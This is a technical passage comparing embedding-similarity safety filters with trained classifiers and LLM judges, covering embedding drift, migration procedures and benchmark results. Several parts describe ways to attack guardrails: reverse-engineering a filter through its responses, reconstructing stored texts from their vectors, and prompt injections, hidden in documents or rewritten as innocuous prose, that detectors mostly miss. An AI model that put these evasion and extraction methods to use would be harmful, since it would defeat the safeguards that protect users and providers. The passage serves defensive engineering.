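An attacker who knows what the bank contains can work out what it is missing. If users can see exact scores, a score of 1.00 makes it nearly certain that a guessed text is in the bank, while a bare refusal shows only that the text was flagged by the bank or a later check. A setting that displays the matched phrase, like the one in WSO2's guard, would show outsiders the bank's entries.

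An attacker can infer the policy even when the scores are hidden. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that closely imitated the guardrails of three commercial chatbots, using only their responses, for less than $85. It didn't recover any stored entries. Rate limits make such probing slower and more expensive, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

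Neither measure helps once someone has copied the stored vectors. Some providers delete the text and keep only the vectors, assuming the vectors reveal nothing about it. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested that assumption on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They trained one model to guess a text from its vector and another to revise the guess so that its embedding moved closer to the original vector. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, this recovered 24.5 per cent of general instructions and 47.4 per cent of health-related ones exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. Many of the other reconstructions were close in meaning to the original. The health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because so many use the same phrases.

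An earlier study from 2023 used different data and a different search, and recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts in its best setting. Longer entries are probably harder to recover word for word, but an attacker looking for gaps in the bank needs only the gist. Entries that began as users' prompts may also contain personal details, so a provider should protect the vectors as carefully as the text.

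According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every reconstruction method it surveys needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. A platform that trains its own model, as TikTok does, can withhold both, but a provider that rents a public model can't withhold the model.

Altering the stored vectors offers limited protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) discusses a scheme that multiplies them all by a secret number, which an attacker can undo by scaling each vector back to length 1. Random noise is harder to remove, but it also makes matching less accurate. If the noise is half as long as the original vector and roughly perpendicular to it, an exact copy of the entry scores only 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. The phishing provider, which blocks above 0.90, would have to lower its threshold to catch even word-for-word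 copies of known violations.

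## When the embedding model changes

The entries, the threshold and most of the defences described so far depend on one particular embedding model. When the provider replaces it, the same text gets a different vector, a change known as embedding drift. The provider may mistakenly compare new prompts with vectors from the old model, or re-embed the bank but keep the old threshold. Even if the provider avoids both mistakes, the new model may rank the entries differently.

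### New prompts against old vectors

The penalty in contrastive training depends only on dot products between vectors. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change those products, so training has no reason to prefer one orientation to another. In symbols, a rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, and

(R**a**) · (R**b**) = **a**ᵀRᵀR**b** = **a** · **b**

Lengths also stay the same, so every cosine similarity is unchanged. Two models could therefore produce the same similarity score for every pair of texts even though their vectors for the same text point in different directions.

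Suppose the phishing provider switches to a model that rotates the old vectors by 180 degrees, which reverses the sign of every number. The table shows each prompt's highest similarity score against the three violations.

| Prompt | Old model for both | New model for both | New prompt, old bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice posing as a lender | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| Leaflet warning about scam emails | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.38 |
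| Lentil soup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The filter makes the same decisions as before if the new model embeds both the requests and the stored violations. But if only the requests are re-embedded, the filter passes the phishing request and blocks the soup request, because the soup request's new vector happens to equal entry C's old one.

Such coincidences happen easily when vectors have two numbers, but are practically impossible when they have 1,536. Cosines between unrelated spaces behave like those of the random vectors in the discussion of hubs, typically differing from 0 by about 0.026 (1/√1,536). Even the best of a million chance scores would be only about 0.12, so none would reach a threshold of 0.8. If the new model is a lightly retrained version of the old one, the two spaces may still be partly aligned, and the scores would fall less.

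Comparing vectors from the old and new models produces no error if the vectors are the same size, because the similarity calculation still works. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small both produce 1,536 numbers, and Google's gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 both produce 3,072 by default. Google's *Embeddings* calls the two Gemini models' embedding spaces "incompatible" and tells customers to re-embed all their data. The mismatch is easier to notice when the vector sizes differ, because a database will normally reject a query of the wrong size.

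A filter that blocks a prompt when its best match scores high enough would let everything through, as it does with a prompt that has no relevant entry. A filter that allows only prompts similar to permitted questions, like the Japanese export-control chatbot's, would refuse everyone, so staff would soon hear about it.

A milder mismatch can occur without a new model. With gemini-embedding-2, developers put an instruction such as "task: classification" in front of the text, and Google says prompts and stored texts must use the same format. A provider that adds the instruction to new prompts but not to its stored entries compares vectors made in different ways.

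### The old threshold on new vectors

Re-embedding the bank puts prompts and entries back in the same space, but the scores may have a different scale. A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, describes a tutoring chatbot that uses similarity to decide whether a student's question is relevant. Its developer used a threshold of 0.7 with text-embedding-ada-002 and, after testing several questions, arrived at 0.2 for text-embedding-3-small. The table shows how three questions scored against an exercise on the prime factors of 15.

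| Student's question | ada-002 | 3-small |
|---|---|---|
| Which statistical software suits this problem? | 0.774 | 0.248 |
| How does the concept apply to everyday situations? | 0.782 | 0.196 |
| How does the topic connect to other areas of mathematics? | 0.790 | 0.217 |

If the developer had kept the threshold at 0.7, the chatbot would have rejected all three. In a violation filter, the same mistake would let through nearly everything except close copies of the entries. After the opposite switch, from a model with widely spread vectors to one with crowded vectors, an unchanged threshold would block almost all traffic, as the cache threshold of 0.55 would have done with gte-base.

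There is no fixed rule for converting a threshold from one embedding model to another, so the provider has to recalibrate on its own traffic. Another participant in the discussion suggested 0.4 as "a pretty good threshold" for the newer model, but that is twice the developer's own value, and all three questions would fail at 0.4.

### Changed rankings

The question about statistical software scored lowest of the three with the old model and highest with the new one. With the old scores, a threshold of 0.78 would have rejected it and accepted the other two. No threshold can do that with the new scores, because any threshold low enough to accept the other two also accepts the software question.

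Three questions whose old scores differed by less than 0.02 are weak evidence of a general problem. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence from a search through a million passages. Across ten pairs of embedding models, 11 to 29 per cent of the new model's ten nearest passages were missing from the old model's nearest 50, depending on the pair.

The 11 per cent came from bge-base and e5-base, which found almost the same share of the relevant passages (88.1 and 88.0 per cent). Models of equal average quality can therefore give different results. After a migration, a filter could keep the same false positive and miss rates while blocking different users and missing different violations.

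Changing the model probably harms content filters less than search engines, because a violation needs to match only one entry and may have several suitable ones. But a small change in the embeddings can easily reverse a narrow margin, such as the one in the phishing bank, where the fake notice scored 0.97 against the benign leaflet and 0.96 against entry A. The new model may also have different hubs, and thresholds set for individual entries under the old model no longer apply.

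### How much drift breaks a filter?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a tiny drift in embeddings can destroy a safety classifier's performance. They embedded 10,000 online comments with two Qwen language models and trained a logistic regression to recognise the toxic ones. They then froze the classifier and altered the embeddings of the 2,000 test comments to imitate a model update.

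The classifier's ROC-AUC started at 85 to 90 per cent. It fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, at a drift setting of 0.02, which Sahoo and colleagues describe as 2 per cent of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72 per cent of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

Their formula describes a far larger change. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, compared with 1 for the embedding. In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding and turns it by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. The same calculation for three noise levels gives:

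| Noise per number | Total length of the noise | Turn | Cosine with the original vector | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° | 0.96 | AUC down by less than 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° | 0.86 | Close to guessing |
| 0.028 | 0.84 | 40° | 0.77 | AUC of 49.75% |

On this reading, the classifier performed well under a turn of up to about 17 degrees. Judging by the cosines, if the phishing provider kept its old bank, its similarity filter would still block an exact copy of an entry at the first noise level, but would send it to review at the second and let it pass at the third.

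Even a 31-degree turn doesn't obviously explain such a complete collapse. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that, at that level, the signal was 2.79 times as strong as the noise. By the same formula, a comment with a typical score would keep its predicted class about 95 per cent of the time. The classifier rescales each dimension before using it, which may have magnified the noise beyond that estimate.

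The results for another kind of drift are harder to explain. Here the researchers moved every embedding by the same amount σ in one fixed direction **v**. A logistic regression ranks comments by **w** · **z** + b, where **z** is the embedding and **w** and b are fixed after training. The shift changes this to

**w** · (**z** + σ**v**) + b = (**w** · **z** + b) + σ(**w** · **v**)

The last term is the same for every comment, so it doesn't change the ranking or ROC-AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

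Scaling the vectors back to length 1 afterwards disturbs this slightly, because even at 0.25, the largest drift tested, their lengths before scaling would typically differ between comments by about 1 per cent. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that every kind of drift, including this one, brought AUC down to between 46 and 52 per cent. Choosing a new direction for each comment wouldn't explain the drop, because a shift of 0.25 spread over 896 numbers is about 0.008 per number, less than the noise that did little harm. Perhaps the code made larger changes than the formula describes.

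If a new embedding model shifts every similarity score by the same amount, many decisions can be wrong because the threshold no longer fits the scores. Recalibrating the threshold corrects these errors.

Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may produce different drift from their simulation, and they list the size of drift in production as unknown. Their 1-degree figure therefore can't be used to predict the effect of an update. Their warning that a classifier can remain confident after its inputs have changed is more useful. A similarity filter that compares new prompts with old vectors is easier to monitor, since its best scores all drop to around 0.1. Changed rankings are harder to notice because the overall spread of scores may look normal.

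### Adapters and the old model

Re-embedding a very large collection can take weeks, so some engineers use an adapter, a small function that translates new vectors into the old space. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, describes how to build one. The operator embeds a sample of about 20,000 stored texts with both models. If **b**ⱼ is the new vector of text j and **a**ⱼ the old one, training looks for the function g that minimises the average of

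‖g(**b**ⱼ) − **a**ⱼ‖²

The simplest adapter only rotates the vectors, which would work perfectly if the two models' embeddings differed only in orientation. Others use a more flexible linear map or a small neural network. The system passes each new query through the new model and the adapter, then searches the old vectors.

In Vejendla's tests on three collections of a million texts, adapters recovered 95 to 99 per cent of the results that full re-embedding would have found, and added less than 10 microseconds per query. When the old model was GloVe, a much simpler and older model, the best adapter recovered only 71.5 per cent.

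Zhao and colleagues argue that an adapter should instead be compared with continuing to use the old model for both queries and stored texts, and is worth having only if it does better. They tested five types of adapter on 15 pairs of models. The table gives the percentage of relevant passages found in the top ten for four of the pairs.

| Old model → new model | Old model kept | Best adapter | Everything re-embedded |
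|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM → bge-base | 83.3 | 56.1 | 88.1 |
| bge-base → e5-base | 88.1 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| bge-base → Qwen3-8B | 88.1 | 78.0 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | 86.5 | 86.9 | 90.7 |

The last pair was the only one of the 15 in which any adapter beat the old model, and the gain was less than half a percentage point. For bge-base and e5-base, the best adapter recovered 95 per cent of the new model's performance, which is within Vejendla's range. It still performed clearly worse than keeping the old model.

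This doesn't fully reconcile the two papers, because most of Zhao and colleagues' adapters fell far short of 95 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how the papers scored results. Vejendla counted the new model's top ten results as correct, while Zhao and colleagues used passages that people had judged relevant. Vejendla's models may also have been unusually compatible, since queries in his tests recovered 59 to 72 per cent of the correct results without any adapter. Two unrelated embedding spaces should give almost none.

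Neither paper tested a content filter, where the argument for keeping the old model is stronger. The threshold is already calibrated for the old model and bank, whereas an adapter changes the scores and would require recalibrating it. As long as the old model remains available, the provider can keep using the existing filter until the new bank is ready.

### Re-embedding a bank of violations

According to both papers, an adapter only postpones re-embedding if the operator wants to retire the old model. A violation bank usually takes little work to re-embed. Vejendla estimates that re-embedding a billion items would take three to six weeks on one GPU. His estimates for a million items range from under an hour in one comparison to about 100 hours in another. At those rates, a bank of 10,000 entries would take about 20 seconds to an hour.

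Zhao and colleagues tested a more gradual method that works better than adapters on large collections. For each query, the system retrieves 50 candidates using the old vectors, embeds any that the new model hasn't yet processed, and ranks the candidates using the new vectors. The method came within 0.3 percentage points of the new model's performance in the move from MiniLM to bge-base, after re-embedding about 26 per cent of a million passages.

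A small bank with heavy traffic wouldn't benefit. If N is the number of entries and each prompt draws K candidates, the share of the bank re-embedded after m prompts is on average at most

1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

With 10,000 entries and 50 candidates per prompt, 99 per cent of the entries could have appeared as candidates after only 1,000 prompts, though it would take longer if a few hubs kept reappearing. Zhao and colleagues found that the candidates for 43,730 queries covered all 45,773 computer functions in a collection. The provider might as well re-embed everything at once.

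Re-embedding requires the original text, image or video, which some providers delete. User prompts may contain personal details, and a platform may not be allowed to keep an illegal image. A provider with only the old vectors can't compute new ones, so the bank becomes useless when the old model shuts down.

An adapter might then be the only option. The provider could train it on suitable public texts, but would have to embed them with both models while the old one still runs. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the adapter would miss many matches. Recovering the text from the vectors is no better, since Elaasar and Lopes could exactly reconstruct fewer than half of even their short texts. It is safer to keep the source material encrypted and separate from the live filter, or to have moderators write a replacement that preserves the violation without the personal details.

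### Retirement dates and version names

A provider that rents an embedding model doesn't control how long the model will be available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced the retirement of its first embedding models in July 2023 and shut them down in January 2024. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. Its November 2026 list of upcoming shutdowns includes no embedding model.

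In April 2026, an email from OpenAI to customers mistakenly included text-embedding-3-small among the models the company was about to retire. OpenAI soon corrected the mistake, according to the forum discussion *Deprecation notice*. In another discussion, *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a developer asked the company to publish the model so that customers wouldn't have to re-embed their "entire history".

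Google gave much less notice for text-embedding-004. According to its Gemini API changelog, it announced on 3 December 2025 that the model would shut down on 14 January 2026, six weeks later. Google Cloud, which offers the same model through a separate service, lists its retirement date as 1 April 2027. A provider therefore needs to check the model's retirement date on the service it uses.

Requests to a retired Google Cloud model typically return an error, which staff can detect. The provider must still decide in advance whether the filter blocks or passes prompts when it can't compute an embedding. Automatically replacing the embedding model would be more dangerous, because every new prompt would get a vector in a space unrelated to the customer's bank. Google made this kind of replacement with a chat model in October 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to its successor,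 gemini-3.8-flash.

A provider that runs a downloadable embedding model can't be forced to retire it, but must maintain it, and attackers can download the same model to study it. geco1235, in *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, considered using a downloadable model after learning on a Google Cloud forum that a new version would mean re-embedding a whole text database.

### Moving to a new model

The procedure below starts long before the old model's shutdown date, because some of the steps are impossible once it has gone.

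1. Pin the version. The provider requests an exact version instead of an alias such as "latest", and stores the version name, vector size, instruction and text-cleaning rules with every entry. The filter refuses to compare vectors whose records differ. It also embeds a fixed sentence every day and compares the result with a stored copy, so a cosine clearly below 1 reveals a change that nobody announced.
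2. Keep the source material. Staff check that they can still retrieve the original or an approved replacement for every entry.
3. Decide whether the new model is better. General benchmarks don't show how well a model separates violations from look-alikes, so the provider tests both models on its own examples. If the new one is no better and the old one isn't about to close, it can skip the migration.
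4. Re-embed the whole bank into a separate store. Until the switch, staff add each new violation to both stores. They also count the vectors, because Google's two models treat a list of texts differently: gemini-embedding-001 returns one vector for each text, while gemini-embedding-2 can combine several inputs into a single vector. A script written for the older model could turn a hundred violations into one meaningless average.
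5. Recalibrate on the full new bank. The provider can reuse its labels, since they belong to the texts and not to the vectors. People need to label only those prompts that score highly for the first time. Thresholds for duplicates and individual entries need new values too, as does the mean vector if the filter subtracts one.
6. Run both systems in parallel. The old filter keeps making the decisions while the new one records what it would have done. If each flags 1,000 of 100,000 prompts and they agree on 700, people have 600 disagreements to read. Those show which users the new filter would newly refuse and which violations it would newly miss, even though both filters flag 1 per cent of traffic.
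7. Test with items whose correct result staff already know, then switch.

The tests in the last step need several kinds of item, because an exact copy of an entry scores 1.00 with any model that embeds both the copy and the entry.

| Test item | Expected result | Likely cause if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of an entry | Score of 1.00 | Prompt and entry come from different models or settings |
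| Known rewording of an entry | Above the threshold | Threshold too high, or the new model separates the two texts |
| Benign look-alike | Below the threshold | Threshold too low, or the new model brings the two texts together |
| Soup recipe | Far below the threshold | Threshold carried over from a model with lower scores |

If the filter misses a rewording, staff can compare the rewording's score with the look-alikes' scores to see whether the threshold is at fault. If the rewording scores above all of them, a lower threshold solves the problem. If it scores below some of them, the provider needs a new entry closer to the rewording, or a second stage that can tell it from the look-alikes. The provider also keeps the old store and threshold after the switch, so that it can return to them while the old model is still running.

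## Comparison with trained classifiers and LLM judges

A violation bank needs vetted entries, a calibrated threshold and new vectors whenever the embedding model changes. A provider willing to do that much work could instead train a classifier or give the written policy to an LLM judge.

### How each method decides

A similarity filter scores a prompt by its closest stored violation. A trained classifier keeps no examples, only weights fitted to them. The simplest kind, a logistic regression on embeddings, computes

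p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **x** + b)))

where **x** is the prompt's embedding. Training chooses **w** and b so that p is high for labelled violations and low for labelled benign prompts. The classifier can therefore give large weights to the numbers that separate scams from warnings about scams, and small weights to those that record the shared subject. Cosine similarity can't make that distinction. Larger classifiers are language models fine-tuned to output a label. A probe is a small classifier that works on the internal activations of the model it protects, so it needs almost no computation of its own.

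A classifier's training examples can be generated instead of collected from past users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generates them from a written "constitution" that defines harmful and permitted content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this lets the company create large amounts of training data and update its classifiers for new threats.

An LLM judge receives the policy along with each item. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models released in October 2025, reasons about an item under whatever policy the provider supplies and then labels it. If a provider that bans phishing decides to allow mock phishing emails for staff training, it can add a sentence to the policy. A trained classifier would need new labelled examples and another training run.

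| | Violation bank | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen violations | Misses whatever resembles no entry | Best on the kinds it was trained on | Can apply a rule without examples |
| Look-alikes | Often flags them | Good if the training data included them | Can weigh stated intent, but results vary |
| Speed of update | Minutes, plus vetting | About a day at best | Minutes, plus testing |
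| Time per item | Tens of milliseconds | 4 to 90 milliseconds | About 1 to 24 seconds |
| Explanation | The matching entry | Usually only a score | Written reasons, which may not match the decision |
| Upkeep | Entries, thresholds, re-embedding | Labels, retraining, tests on old threats | Policy wording, changes of model |

### The NVIDIA study

Few published tests compare all three methods. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations against the same nine jailbreak methods, but did not include embedding-based detectors. No configuration was best on every measure. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, had the best combined score for security, speed, memory use and false alarms, but it let through about 60 per cent of the attacks. GuardReasoner, an LLM guard that generates reasoning before giving a verdict, allowed the fewest successful attacks when checking prompts, but it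 used the most memory.

Galinkin and Sablotny, of NVIDIA, came closer to a full comparison. They tested the nearest-neighbour lookup described earlier and also trained several kinds of classifier on embeddings from four models. The most successful was a random forest, which combines the predictions of a set of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the data and applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the embedding.

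| Detector | Embedding model | F1 | Benign prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest entry | NV-Embed | 0.793 | 3.13% | 11.96% |
| Ten nearest entries | NV-Embed | 0.754 | 4.13% | 12.57% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 0.824 | 2.36% | 13.13% |
| Random forest | Snowflake | 0.833 | 0.92% | 21.88% |

The forest has the highest F1, but it missed nearly twice as many jailbreaks as the lookup while raising less than a third of the false alarms. Because the two detectors ran at different false positive rates, the table doesn't show which would miss fewer jailbreaks at the same rate. The forest's lower false positive rate suits a service where violations are rare. If one prompt in a thousand broke the policy, about 7.8 per cent of the forest's flags would be correct, compared with 2.7 per cent of the lookup's.

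The neural network is fairer to compare with the lookup because both used NV-Embed, and there training raised F1 by only 0.03. The gain must have been larger with Snowflake's embeddings, since NV-Embed was the best model for lookups. It may have been much larger, because the lookup's F1 matches, to four decimal places, its average in a separate cross-validation, in which the researchers trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest, five times over. If the figure comes from that test, it should be compared with the forest's cross-validation average of 0.974 rather than the forest's 0.833.

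The ranking changed on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts to a chatbot, and JailbreakHub, which contains prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and similar sites. The researchers compared their forests with existing guards on these two outside collections but did not run the lookup.

| Detector | ToxicChat: F1 | Benign flagged | Jailbreaks missed | JailbreakHub: F1 | Benign flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
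|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, Snowflake | 0.283 | 0.2% | 81.3% | 0.960 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Forest, NVE5 | 0.333 | 4.6% | 29.7% | 0.619 | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.529 | 2.0% | 18.7% | 0.303 | 50.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo as judge | 0.089 | 34.0% | 8.8% | 0.212 | 72.1% | 14.6% |

On ToxicChat, the best forest from the first test missed four jailbreaks in five, and Prompt Guard did better. On JailbreakHub, the same forest beat every rival by a wide margin. Galinkin and Sablotny call JailbreakHub the most realistic of the collections, but it comes from the same research project as most of their training data. The forest scored higher there than on its own held-out prompts, so its training data probably included prompts very similar to those in JailbreakHub. ToxicChat is therefore the better test of unfamiliar traffic, and a lookup that used the same stored prompts might well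 have done badly on it too.

The judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long outdated. Newer judges do far better, so its results are now only of historical interest. It flagged between a third and three-quarters of benign prompts in the outside collections, and the researchers concluded that general-purpose language models were "still not very effective" at this task. For their own test, they list a false positive rate of 3.13 per cent for the judge, the same as for the lookup. That must be an error, because the judge's F1 of 0.244 implies a rate of about 50 per cent.

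### Violations without examples

A judge should have its greatest advantage on harms for which nobody has collected examples. JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, allows a rough check. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested six judges on it, including a commercial product called JEV, and they caught 79 to 89 per cent of the harmful requests. The multilingual search described earlier, with its bank of English jailbreaks, caught 23 per cent of them.

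The comparison uses the same collection but different thresholds. The search flagged about 1 per cent of benign prompts, while JEV flagged 27 per cent and another judge, GLM-5.2, flagged 9 per cent. The judges' looser settings explain part of their lead, as does the mismatch between the disguised jailbreaks in the bank and the plain requests in the test. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points probably reflects a real advantage.

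Classifiers do best on data like their training data. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter guard called ARBITER, each on a different collection. On ToxicChat's test prompts, the version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 0.82, while the other two scored 0.72 and 0.68. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores of 0.79 and 0.80 on ToxicChat for its two judges, which worked from a short written policy. On this evidence, a judge with a written policy does better than a classifier trained on a different collection and slightly worse than one trained on the same collection. But the two reports may have used different versions of ToxicChat. Neither report's scores can be compared with the NVIDIA scores, which count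 only jailbreaks as violations.

OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's internal test was harder because it gave the judge several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3 per cent of items, and GPT-5 on 43.2 per cent. Those models are more than a year old, but a provider with a long policy should still test how often a judge applies all of it correctly.

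When classifiers fail on unfamiliar material, their scores may not show it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released classifiers that detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a language model will process. He fixed each classifier's threshold at the level that flagged 1 per cent of benign prompts in one collection. The classifiers missed 1 to 14 per cent of jailbreaks, a familiar kind of attack, but 69, 69 and 97 per cent of harmless-sounding instructions hidden in documents to make the model abandon its task. They also missed nearly all attacks that a language model had rewritten as innocuous prose.

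Biswas emphasises that the classifiers missed attacks with high confidence, giving them an average attack probability of 1 per cent or less. This follows largely from his thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028, because an attack was missed only if it scored below the threshold. The miss rates are more important because they show how many real attacks scored that low.

The small LLM judge Qwen2.5-7B had the same weakness. It missed 80.5 per cent of the hidden instructions at its fixed threshold, although it usually scored them higher than benign documents (ROC-AUC 0.909). A lower threshold would have caught many of them. Judges that output scores therefore need recalibration on new kinds of traffic, just as similarity filters do.

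A classifier's low probability is an estimate that the prompt is benign, whereas a low best similarity means only that the bank of known violations holds nothing like it. A provider can therefore have a person review prompts that resemble neither known violations nor ordinary traffic.

### Look-alikes and harmless twins

How well a classifier handles look-alikes, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, depends on its training. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares several classifiers on the same prompts, with each threshold set to flag 1 per cent of the benign ones. When the benign prompts were routine instructions, Google's ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95 per cent of the harmful prompts. It caught only 15 to 31 per cent when the benign prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about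 how to "kill" a computer process, because its threshold had to be much higher to let these prompts pass. WildGuard, another classifier, caught at least 97.5 per cent in both cases. This is one of the few comparisons that use the same data and false positive rate for every classifier, but it doesn't include a similarity filter.

Classifiers can also learn the wrong distinction. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect injected instructions in the emails, files and web pages an AI agent processes. In the usual training data, the benign examples come from other moments in the same conversations as the attacks, so a probe can score well by learning when attacks tend to occur. A classifier using only seven numbers, which described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached a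 ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

To expose this shortcut, the researchers gave each attack a harmless twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also wrote look-alikes, which kept the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. They then retrained the probes with both among the benign examples. The table gives medians over six language models at the default threshold of 0.5, for applications in the probes' training data.

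| Harmless item | Flagged after standard training | Flagged after training with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Twin without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Ordinary instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The remedy also worked for a simple text classifier, which went from flagging 81 per cent of look-alikes to 4 per cent. However, in applications the probes hadn't seen, the retrained probes still raised few false alarms but caught only 58 per cent of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95 per cent for the standard probes.

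A classifier uses a violation and its benign twin to adjust its weights, which changes how it treats every later prompt. A violation bank can't learn from the pair this way. It can store the twin as a benign entry, but that entry also exempts nearby violations, as the phishing leaflet did.

### Does a bank adapt fastest?

The usual argument for a bank is that a new entry works at once, while a classifier needs retraining. TikTok could respond to a new trend within a day using its bank, compared with five days using a classifier, and Meta's Class-RAG could take in new examples within minutes to hours. But retraining has since become faster. Ming and colleagues report that the Chinese security company Sangfor now retrains its guard, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, for a new threat in 16 to 24 hours. Its staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours.

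Sangfor uses nearest neighbours to find new harms instead of blocking known ones. For each conversation x, the system calculates the average distance to its ten nearest training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) Σᵢ (1 − cos(E(x), E(xᵢ)))

Sangfor's system collects and clusters conversations whose distance is high, whereas a violation filter acts on high similarity. Once a cluster has 30 members, security staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise. The search is meant to catch subjects nobody has named yet, but Sangfor learns of most missed subjects from its customers, for example when a bank notices that the guard let through requests for help with gambling. Automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques is unreliable, so staff rely on customers, internal tests and published research to find them.

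After staff confirm a threat, which takes about two hours, the rest of the process is automatic:

1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half benign, in roughly five hours. If the harm is a new subject, all the benign examples are look-alikes on that subject, so the guard can't succeed by recognising the topic.
2. Another program spends about three hours checking the examples. It keeps all those that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones.
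3. The company trains a fresh copy of the guard on everything it has kept from this and earlier rounds, which takes about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors.
4. The new guard goes live if its F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95 and has not dropped by more than 0.05 on any old one. A near miss leads to about eight more hours of corrective training.

On six new threats, F1 scores rose from a range of 0.22–0.84 to 0.96–0.99. Scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same or improved. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, for which the models that write the examples weren't good enough.

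Ming and colleagues criticise guards that retrieve stored attacks, saying that someone must encounter an attack before the guard can store it and that such guards cope poorly with variants. Part of this criticism also applies to their own system, which needs at least 30 examples of each threat. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time spent gathering these examples. The researchers also didn't test a violation bank on their six threats, so their results can't show how much a bank would have caught in the meantime.

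A bank still responds fastest to a single confirmed example, but its lead over a well-automated classifier is now about a day. After that, the retrained classifier probably covers far more variations. The Rapid Response experiments also suggest this, since a guard fine-tuned on imitations of one example stopped most altered attacks.

When a policy changes, an LLM judge can be updated as quickly as a bank of known violations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI model on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, lets the company update policies faster than retraining a classifier would. A single sentence in a judge's policy can also cover a whole class of violations or create an exception, which would require many separate changes to a bank.

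### Cost and latency

The times below come from different hardware and prompts, so small differences between rows mean little. The rows for ARBITER and its baseline are an exception, because Islam and colleagues ran both on the same 500 prompts and the same processor.

| Check | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that shares the protected model's computation | 4 ms | *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* |
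| Small classifier on an embedding | 38–45 ms | *Reflex-Guard* |
| Fine-tuned guard with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 50–90 ms | *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* |
| Baseline guard without reasoning | 67 ms | Islam and colleagues |
| ARBITER, with reasoning | 664 ms | Islam and colleagues |
| JEV | 0.7 s | *Same Attack, Different Judge* |
| Other LLM judges | 4–24 s | *Same Attack, Different Judge* |

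Checking a prompt against a violation bank should take about as long as running the small classifier on its embedding. Both have to embed the prompt first, and searching a few thousand entries adds only milliseconds. The classifiers in *Reflex-Guard* caught about 96 per cent of harmful prompts, and a provider that already computes embeddings can add such a classifier with almost no extra computation.

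Reasoning made ARBITER about ten times slower than its baseline, and it doesn't necessarily make a guard more accurate. When Islam and colleagues added ordinary reasoning with standard training, F1 fell in all nine combinations of training and test collection. Their method, which generates arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading and gives the final label more weight in training, did better than no reasoning in eight of the nine.

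The delay a judge adds may matter more than its price. JEV costs $0.042 per million input tokens, so checking a million prompts of 500 tokens each, including the instructions, would cost about $21. But a chatbot user would notice a wait of several seconds. A provider can avoid the wait by running the judge while the chatbot is answering and stepping in if the judge finds a violation. OpenAI does this in some cases, but a user may then see part of a forbidden answer before the provider steps in.

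### Explanations and upkeep

With a bank, a reviewer can see which stored violation the prompt matched, but can see which rule that violation broke only if someone recorded it. A classifier usually gives only a score.

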